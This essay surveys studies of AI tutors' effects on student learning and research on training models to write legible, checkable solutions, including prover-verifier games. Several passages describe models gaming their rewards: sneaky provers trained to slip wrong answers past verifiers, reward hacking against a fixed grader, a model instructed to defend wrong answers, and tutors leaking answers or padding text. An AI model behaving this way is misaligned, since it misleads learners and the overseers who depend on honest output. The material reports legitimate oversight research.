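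According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the students without AI.

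If the researchers had stopped after the practice sessions, they would have concluded that both chatbots worked and that one worked very well. But the practice scores measured what a student and a chatbot could do together. The students seem to have made the same mistake about themselves. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

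Shen and Tamkin (2026) found similar trouble among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 people with at least a year's experience of the programming language Python to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

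The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does and widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and so are a kind of planted-error test. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest on debugging because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. This is worrying if we hope programmers will catch mistakes in AI-written code.

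Participants used the assistant in different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted into six patterns by watching screen recordings:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
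| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows got their code in nearly the same way, but those in the first row then asked about it. Those who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except the people who had the AI write everything, so understanding didn't take them much extra time.

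This table supports only tentative conclusions, because each group is tiny and the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about concepts may be the kind who would learn a new library well anyway.

Self-assessments were more accurate here than in the Turkish school. The programmers without AI correctly said they had learned more than those with it. Perhaps experienced programmers can tell when they have skipped learning something, or perhaps people notice this more easily after pasting in a whole solution than after getting help with algebra.

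Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it is to run a test without AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could watch screen recordings, and saw participants scrolling through the quiz to find answers in the wording of other questions, so they split it over several pages.

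### Three trials of AI tutors

Three larger trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, and the results range from a clear gain to an apparent loss.

The gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Half the classes used the company's Gemini tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. About three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and only 2% gave a solution outright.

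Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside organization wrote and ran. That is roughly the difference between the middle of the class and the 60th percentile, although given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more.

An AI tutor was available in Tennessee schools for two years and made little visible difference. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools where students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, students spent those sessions practising on Khan Academy, a learning website, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers.

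These students improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with the other grades, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Most hardly used the tutor, Khanmigo. The typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. We can therefore learn much more from the trial about the effect of making explanations available than about the quality of those explanations.

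The apparent loss came from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues. It covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and took part much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

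This trial can't support the conclusion that AI tutoring harms students, though newspaper readers could easily draw it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If about 15% also used it in the sections behind the headline figure, and non-users were unaffected, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

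Something else probably lowered the grades. Instructors set them, and there were so few instructors that differences in how they teach and mark may not have averaged out. Some may also have run their courses differently because they had the assistant. The assistant also did little tutoring. Only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term, and the rest left it on the default setting, which answers questions directly. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The university is still holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

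### How the help was given

Giving students answers seems to do harm, but withholding them does not seem to be enough to make AI helpful. The Turkish experiment supports the first point because it compared two chatbots built on the same model. The version that gave hints avoided the harm, but its users did no better than students who had practised alone. Khanmigo also withholds answers, and there is no sign that it added anything to ordinary practice.

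Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain from AI with no special instructions. Undergraduates read about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with AI and some without. They all then took supervised tests without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test of facts and concepts, and the advantage remained a week later.

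Part of the difference may come from what the students would have been doing without AI. In the Turkish school and the Trio experiment, people without AI were practising the skill the test measured, so people whose AI did the work for them missed that practice. Someone learning about a new topic may spend much of the time looking for material, and loses less when an AI supplies it. Students' essays on the later tests, which called for more than knowledge of the topic, changed little.

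It also seems to matter whether students have to ask for help themselves. In Tennessee, students had to notice that they were confused, open a chat and put the problem into words. In Sierra Leone, the teacher had planned the lesson around the tutor, and 69% of students used it for at least the 12 hours Google had asked for. Khan Academy has since drawn the same conclusion and redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts during practice without students having to ask.

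The Sierra Leone and Tennessee studies differ in too many other ways for us to credit the lesson plan alone. In Sierra Leone, the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and held discussions, and they were compared with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. The comparison students in Tennessee already had small-group teaching and other mathematics software. Google describes what it tested as a combination of teaching, work with classmates and AI.

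We can learn more from trials that vary how people use the same tool. At a university in Chile, some econometrics students received three emails before the final exam telling them to use their course's AI assistant as a tutor. The emails suggested asking it to go step by step, set practice questions and look for mistakes in their reasoning. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports that these students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the exam, mostly because they answered open questions better. That is a large effect for three emails, and I want to see it repeated.

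In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), classes with AI tools designed by their own instructors improved by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that were mostly in person, on paper and supervised. Part of the sharp contrast with Maryland may come from the better test.

Most of the AI models in these experiments are now at least a year old. Newer models explain better, but they are also better at producing a complete solution that a student can copy, so it isn't clear whether they would improve or worsen the results.

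*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes linking records of how people use AI to tests they take without it, while randomly varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. A similar experiment would work for proofs. Half of a number theory seminar could read Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof and the other half Naskręcki's atlas. A week later, everyone could look for an error planted in the step from the ceiling to the zeros, which both texts explain. With twenty people, the experiment could detect only a large difference, but we would still learn more from it than from asking which text they liked.

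## Can models be trained to write solutions that are easy to check?

A seminar of twenty number theorists could compare two guides to a proof, but nobody could train a model that way, because training takes many thousands of judgements and each has to be quick and cheap. Most researchers have therefore aimed for *legibility*, a simpler goal than understanding. Legibility is how clear and easy to check a solution is for a less capable reader. Researchers train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, and hope that people will find them easier to check too.

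### A game between two networks

The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where a proof can be an exchange between two parties. A powerful prover, which may be lying, tries to convince a limited verifier that the answer to some question is yes. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

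*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a way of training neural networks. The training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not yes is correct. The two rewards therefore conflict only when the correct answer is no.

One test used small grids of red and blue squares, each with a single plus sign hidden in it. The prover always claimed that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for a position to check. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most convincing patch available, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected the claim. The networks learned to use positions as proofs without being instructed to do so.

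A verifier can also do well merely by picking up on a giveaway in the prover's messages. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The frozen verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. In the same test, a verifier that had trained with an always-cooperative prover accepted all of them.

The order of moves also matters. Anil and colleagues proved that the game works as intended when the verifier first commits to one rule for all questions and the prover then responds. If the prover has to commit first, any information in its messages can help the verifier say no, so its safest strategy is to send messages that contain none. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and never learn to check anything. If both move at once, they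 can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover.

### Correct solutions that people couldn't follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models at OpenAI. They used grade-school word problems, which are relatively easy and have known answers.

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

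The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the judges did well on solutions written before this training, but were slower on solutions written after it and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

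Nothing in the reward had favoured obscure writing. It took no account of the reader at all, and this was enough.

### One round of the game

To bring the reader back in, Kirchner and colleagues used the large model as the prover and a model with about a thousandth of its training compute as the verifier. A prompt puts the prover into one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. Each round goes like this:

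1. Collect correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers, and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. In the helpful role, reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. In the sneaky role, reward it for *wrong* solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. Replace some of the verifier's training examples with the new solutions and start again.

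The prover and the verifier both return to their original state at the start of each round, so only the verifier's mix of training examples changes between rounds. The two models also train on different problems.

We can write V(x, z) for the score that the verifier gives to solution z of problem x. For every correct solution a and incorrect solution b of the same problem, the verifier's training tries to increase

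log σ(V(x, a) − V(x, b))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a is the correct one. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. (A small extra term keeps the scores near zero.)

For the prover, the researchers take a batch of solutions to one problem, written in one role, and subtract the batch's average score from each. Call the result V′. The reward R is then

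R = c · r · V′ if V′ is positive, and R = −1 otherwise

Here c is 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

One of OpenAI's sample problems concerns three ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and the verifier gives them these (invented) scores, which average 0.25:

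| Solution | Answer | V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and correct | 45 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| B: correct but muddled | 45 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| C: clear, but takes 5 × 9 to be 36 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| D: muddled and wrong | 12 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −1 |

(In the real training each role writes its own batch. Using the same four solutions for both makes the rewards easier to compare.)

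The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like A, and the sneaky prover learns to write more like C. The false multiplication in C comes from a real sneaky solution. In the next round, the verifier's training examples include C. The verifier had given only a 73% chance that A, rather than C, was the correct solution, and training raises this. If C's score falls to −1 and the other scores stay the same, the average becomes −0.25 and C drops below it. The sneaky prover now gets −1 for C and has to find another trick.

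The table also shows that, in the helpful role, solution B, which is correct but muddled, scores slightly lower than C, which is incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues knew that their reward could favor convincing writing over correct answers. They also tried a stricter rule that gave a solution the verifier's score if its answer suited the role and a fixed penalty if it didn't, but training went worse. They think this happened because the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize which role had written a solution instead of checking whether it was correct. Under the reward in the table, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly late in the first round but did little better than guessing in the last round.

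### What the equilibrium guarantees

Behind the training is a theorem about an idealized version of the game. In this version, any solution whose answer suits the role earns more than any solution whose answer doesn't, and among those that suit it, a higher score from the verifier earns more. The verifier chooses its rule first, knowing that the provers will then respond in whatever way pays them best. An equilibrium is a set of choices that neither side can improve on under that order of play. (The technical name is a Stackelberg equilibrium.)

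According to the theorem, the game is at an equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, the verifier accepts all of its solutions, and the verifier gives no credit to any wrong solution that any prover could write. If a wrong solution could get past the verifier, the sneaky prover would use it, which would lower the verifier's payoff. Since the verifier chooses first, its best strategy must account for this response, so it chooses a rule that no wrong solution can get past.

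That works only if such a rule is available. The proof assumes a perfect verifier is available, an assumption Anil and colleagues stated explicitly in their own proof. It also lets the provers write any solution, while a real language model can produce only some. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for an approximate equilibrium.

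Another gap would remain even at a perfect equilibrium, because the game judges a solution only by its final answer. In the problem about ages, someone who swaps the two multipliers will make Shawna 15 instead of 9, then multiply by 3 and still get the right age for the father, 45. The game counts this solution as correct even though the reasoning is wrong.

### A tougher verifier and subtler mistakes

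As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to get wrong answers past the verifier. To check that this wasn't a side effect of having one model play both roles, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that were only sneaky. These also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Some attackers could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

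The wrong solutions that got through also changed. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, spent paragraphs on the word "lemonade" and on whether the seller had a plan. A later one, about painting an apartment, had a single error. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons of paint when three were enough.

The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions turned to nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become any harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they hadn't tuned the training for each size.

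Later work helps explain why the verifier has to keep learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model on medical questions with a grader that never changed. With a weak grader, the model's score on an independent medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, because the model was learning to write what the grader rewarded. With a much better grader, the score kept rising.

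More recent models make decent verifiers even without such training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions in an exchange with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't know that anything was wrong. Haiku rejected about 94% of these defences, and 91% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. But Sonnet was following an instruction to deceive and, unlike the sneaky provers, hadn't been trained against its verifier. Such training would probably have uncovered more of Haiku's weaknesses.

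### What the judges could spot

The main test with people, which used 75 judges and 15,983 judgements, supports the method well for helpful solutions. Judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those written before any training, and far more of them were correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that writing for a small model had helped people too.

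The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. Judges got worse at spotting them from round to round, which suggests that mistakes that are hard for a small model to find are hard for people as well. But these results come from a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over the course of a month. They may simply have got tired of the task. (Practice would have worked the other way, so the true effect could also be larger.)

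The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the same model was trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their figure might be too pessimistic because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, which are different tasks. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to write it up.

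### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In February 2026, Kim and Lee trained a *solver* only for correct answers, then stopped training it. A second model, the *translator*, takes the problem and the solver's rough work and rewrites that work in a form that a small verifier can check.

The game is now between the translator and the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must convince the verifier while ending with the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. If the solver was wrong, the reward changes sign, so a faithful translation is penalized more the further its score is above average. Without this change, training would teach the translator to make the solver's mistakes look good.

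Kim and Lee also change what counts as checkable. The 2024 version required the prover to get every problem right. Theirs requires the verifier to accept every translation with a correct answer and reject every text with a wrong one, so a solver that fails on some problems can still have checkable solutions to the rest. They prove that their game is at an equilibrium exactly when the verifier meets this requirement and the translator always keeps the solver's answer. The proof again assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

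Kim and Lee tested the method on grade-school problems with small, already outdated models. Training raised the solver's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%. The solver and translator together got 56.9%, so the tax was almost gone. The same model reached only 22.3% when they trained it in something close to the original game.

These numbers overstate the method's advantage. The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell the model to end with it. The model did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost guaranteed. The 22.3% may also be unfairly low, because in that game the model had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of the tax. Current reasoning models usually work through a problem in one text and present the answer in another, so they already do part of what the decoupled version does.

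Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, but no people judged them, so the only evidence is samples. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. The untrained translator explained this in five tedious steps. After eight rounds, its solution was short and tidy. It stated that 42 books went out on the first day, calculated that 3 × 42 = 126 went out on the second, and gave the total.

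The addition is missing. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. To tell which solution is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and add 42 and 126, and neither solution helps with that. This is a single example, but the reward allows such omissions. The verifier learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, and if it can do so without seeing a step, the reward gives the translator no incentive to include that step.

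"Faithful" also has a narrow meaning here. Kim and Lee's translator counts as faithful if its last line agrees with the solver's, even if the solver got there by a completely different route. Normally, a faithful explanation would reflect how the result was obtained or why it holds. An explanation that takes a different route may be fine for a reader who wants a good reason to believe the answer, provided it is sound, but it could badly mislead someone trying to find out what the solver did.

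### Other ways to reward legibility

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) take a different approach from the prover-verifier game. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, they test whether a piece of reasoning is sufficient without the question. They delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model infer it twice, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. If the two inferred answers agree, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

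When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle they tried. In a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. Adding a reward for sufficiency restored the steps and kept accuracy about the same. A model could earn this reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also measured sufficiency after removing any restatement of the question, and it still rose. They point out, however, that reasoning can pass their test and still lack some of the necessary steps.

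In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut the model's solution off partway and give the beginning to a smaller model to finish. The first model earns a reward if the second reaches the right answer. On a standard set of competition problems, a Qwen model trained this way scored 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training. A Llama model scored lower than with ordinary training on single attempts (45.0% against 50.0%), but higher when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. The legibility tax, meaning the accuracy lost by training for solutions that are easy to check, therefore seems to depend on the model and the scoring method, and in some set-ups there is none.

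Without such rewards, models differ a lot in how much their work helps a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial reasoning from 12 openly available models to two much smaller ones and measured how often the smaller models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was third in accuracy, so a model can be both accurate and easy to follow, though Kimi's reasoning was also among the longest and most repetitive. The scoring models that developers use to grade answers in training didn't give higher scores for this kind of help, so we shouldn't expect it to improve by itself.

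All of these methods need problems with a known final answer, and a proof has none. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept bad proofs as valid. DeepSeek trained its model to assess and improve its own proofs, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This method doesn't need final answers, but a model that checks its own work is writing for a reader as strong as itself. In Kirchner's experiments, training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that people found hard to follow.

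### What the judges might have learned

A proof assistant's kernel is close to an ideal verifier by the standards of the game, yet it easily accepted 17 million lines of Lean. Training against a weak verifier can therefore help people only if the verifier has trouble with the same things they do, such as muddled wording and missing steps. A small language model apparently does, at least on word problems. Kirchner and colleagues tested only one set of problems, so it is unknown whether this would hold for a 700-page proof.

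Even on word problems, we know only that people could judge the solutions. The researchers instructed the prover to maximize the reader's understanding of the problem, but rewarded it based on the final answer and the verifier's score. The judges clicked "True" or "False" and never found out whether they had been right. The researchers also limited each judge to four hours to prevent fatigue and keep them from learning as they went.

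This was a sensible way to compare the texts, since judges who improved with practice would have made differences between the texts harder to detect. The problems were also too easy to teach most adults anything. But a solution can be easy to judge because every line is a small sum, yet leave the reader no better at deciding which sums to do. The experiment could have tested for this by asking people, after they judged solutions to the problem about ages, to solve one in which the father is 60 and Aliya's age is missing. They would have had to see that the same two relationships now call for division, 60 ÷ 5 ÷ 3 = 4. Neither OpenAI's judges nor anyone else in these studies had to solve a new problem, so the studies could not measure learning or reward models for helping people learn.

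## Can models be trained to make people understand?

Training strengthens the behavior it rewards. The legibility experiments rewarded solutions that a small model could judge, and people found those solutions easier to judge as well. If we want explanations that people learn from, the obvious approach is to reward learning. But learning is slow and expensive to measure, so it's tempting to reward something that usually accompanies it and is easier to measure.

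### Two explanations of one puzzle

Suppose a model writes two explanations of how many matches it takes to find the champion of a 64-player knockout tournament with no draws.

> *Explanation A.* The first round has 32 matches, which leaves 32 players. The second round has 16 matches, and the later rounds have 8, 4, 2 and 1. That makes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 matches.

> *Explanation B.* Exactly one player goes home after each match, and by the end everyone except the champion has gone. How many players went home, and how many matches did that take?

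Each reader rates one explanation out of 5, puts it away, and then tries the tournament again along with some new problems. One of these is about a chocolate bar with 6 rows of 8 squares. A break splits one piece in two along a straight line. How many breaks does it take to separate all 48 squares? Every break adds one piece, so getting from 1 piece to 48 takes 47 breaks, whatever their order. The tournament works the same way, except that each match eliminates one player.

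The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and explanation C consists of the words "The answer is 63"):

| Explanation | Rating out of 5 | Same puzzle, after | New problems, before | New problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds up the rounds | 4.5 | 95% | 20% | 25% |
| B: counts the losers | 3.8 | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| C: gives the answer | 1.5 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A model rewarded for ratings would learn to write like A, which is complete, has a small sum on every line, and leaves the reader nothing to do. It would learn to write like B if we instead rewarded learner gain, the rise in score on new problems. B leaves the last step to the reader, which some people will find annoying.

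The test can't reuse the puzzle that the model has just explained, because C does best in the third column even though it teaches nothing. Changing the number of players wouldn't help much either. A model could write "subtract one from the number of players", and its readers would get the right answer for 128 or 1,000 players but still be unable to solve the chocolate puzzle.

The model also mustn't be given the readers' new problems, or it could include an answer in its explanation, such as that a bar of 48 squares takes 47 breaks. People often do a little better on a second test just because they have taken the first. If readers who saw no explanation went from 20% to 23%, then A accounts for only 2 of its 5 points, and B for 27 of its 30.

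We can now compare four things that a developer might pay for:

| Reward | What it pays for | A cheap way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader ratings | Readers who feel they have understood | Write smoothly and pass lightly over the hard step |
| Shortness | Fewer words or symbols | Leave steps out, or hand them to automation |
| A proxy learner's gain | Better answers from a model that stands in for the reader | Give away the answer, or use wording that helps only models |
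| A human learner's gain on new problems | People who can use the idea | Coach readers for the questions they will probably get |

Goodhart's law, which Tao applied to counting solved problems, applies to the measure in every row. When people write explanations without thinking about the measure, the well-liked ones and the short ones may well be better on average. But training searches for whatever scores highest, so it will find explanations that score well without teaching people much. The last row's measure is the hardest to cheat, because a model that prepares people for a wide enough range of unfamiliar problems has more or less taught them.

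### Paying for shorter proofs

Shortness is the easiest of the four to measure, and for formal proofs a kernel can guarantee that the shorter version is still correct. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten proofs, because provers rewarded only for correctness can produce very long ones. One AI system's Lean proof of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the written version.

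Their model receives a proof x and writes a new proof y of the same statement. If Lean accepts y and it is no longer than x, the reward is the fraction saved:

(length of x − length of y) / length of x

Otherwise the reward is zero. Length means the number of tokens, the small units of Lean code, so using longer names or adding comments doesn't increase it. After training, the system writes many shortened versions of a proof, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and repeats the process on that version.

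This shortened proofs by 87% on average on one standard set of competition problems, by 57% on harder undergraduate ones and by 49% on four Olympiad proofs. Some of the savings would please any reader, since the originals contained commands that did nothing at all. But one of their examples shows what else the reward pays for. The problem gives three equations and asks for a proof that abc = −56:

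3a + b + c = −3

a + 3b + c = 9

a + b + 3c = 19

The original proof takes 214 tokens. It subtracts the first equation from each of the others to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, finds a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies them. The shortened proof takes 11 tokens, which earns a reward of about 0.95. It states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to Lean's automatic commands, so a reader never finds out what b and c are.

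Neither version contains the idea that a good teacher would point out. Adding the three equations gives 5(a + b + c) = 25, so the three numbers add up to 5. Each left-hand side is that sum plus twice one of the unknowns. The first equation therefore becomes 5 + 2a = −3, and the other two are just as quick to solve. Someone who has seen this can do the same with ten unknowns, where the method of the 214-token proof would become tedious.

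The reward can also favour brute force. Gu and colleagues found several shortened proofs that took Lean much longer to check, usually because trying every case took fewer symbols than a cleverer argument. When they told the system to minimize checking effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared and the results were only slightly longer. They point out that the method works with any measure a computer can calculate from the proof. That excludes whether a person can use the idea elsewhere.

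An 87% cut in length doesn't necessarily make a proof 87% easier to understand, but shortening is still useful. The shorter proofs were slightly better training data for other provers, and a person writing an explanation would rather start from a proof without useless steps.

### A model in the reader's place

A *proxy learner* is a model that stands in for the human reader during training. It can read thousands of explanations an hour, and we can test it after each one. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) used one to train a teacher model. The teacher was given each problem with its correct solution, so it didn't have to solve the problem, only explain how to reach the solution.

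The researchers then gave a student model the problem and the explanation. They measured the probability it assigned to each token of the correct solution instead of having it write an answer. This gives a finer score than right or wrong, so even a poor teacher gets feedback on which of its explanations were less bad.

On its own, this score has the same weakness as retesting people on the tournament. An explanation that contains the solution makes the solution very probable. So the researchers subtracted a second term. Leaving out some details, the reward is

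S − 3K

S is the average log-probability that the student gives to the correct solution after reading the explanation. K measures how differently the teacher and the student would continue the explanation at each point. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is large if a step makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

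One of their sample problems is to find the values x⁴ + 4x² + 4 can take when x is zero or more. The answer is every number from 4 upwards. An explanation that opens with "the smallest value is 4" would surprise a student who doesn't know that yet. Starting with x = 0, which gives 4, and then showing that the other two terms grow with x would surprise the student much less.

When Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without K in the reward, it did learn to copy out the solution as its explanation. They then trained new students on each teacher's explanations and tested them on unseen problems in competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Students of the copying teacher averaged 34.1%, worse than the untrained student's 39.2%, while students of the teacher trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%.

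A third teacher cheated more subtly, by padding its text. S and K are both averages, and the full reward adds a small term to each for the single worst token. This teacher was trained without those terms, so one hard step counted for little in a long text. Asked how many sheets of paper a double-sided document needs, it worked through the same small cases repeatedly. The First Proof referees also complained about padding, though nobody has shown that it had the same cause.

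The teacher had about a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1, whose tidied-up reasoning had been the best training material in the comparison. Students trained on that reasoning averaged 46.6%. The 2.9-point lead is less reliable than it looks, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems, and the two students' one-problem difference on it accounts for more than a third of the lead.

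Another experiment supports the method better. Before training a teacher model with reinforcement learning, the researchers had it write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked them by the reward. They then trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all the second-ranked, and so on. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better on the unseen problems, with a correlation of more than 0.89. So a reward based only on the explained problem can predict how well a learner will do on other problems, at least when the learner is a model.

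However, these students learned differently from people. They went through about 17,000 explanations three times, adjusting their parameters, while a person reads one explanation, perhaps twice, and then has to use the idea. The students also came from the same family of models as the student in the reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of learners.

### Tutors that give the answer away

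A tutor has more ways than a writer to help a student, and more ways to cheat. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor model on conversations with a student model about mathematics problems. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times. Other models acted as judges, and checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

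(share of attempts that were correct) − λ if any judge objected

The number λ is the penalty for the objection, subtracted from the tutor's reward. Suppose a tutor that gives away the answer gets its student to 90%, and a tutor that only gives hints gets its student to 50%. With λ = 0, the first tutor's reward is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5. With λ = 0.75, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.15 and the second's stays at 0.5, so training now favours hints.

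The results followed this arithmetic:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would pick the second tutor, which nearly always told the student the answer. Tutors with a low penalty also found ways to partly give away the answer, such as asking "2 + 3 = ?" when the student needed 5, despite instructions not to.

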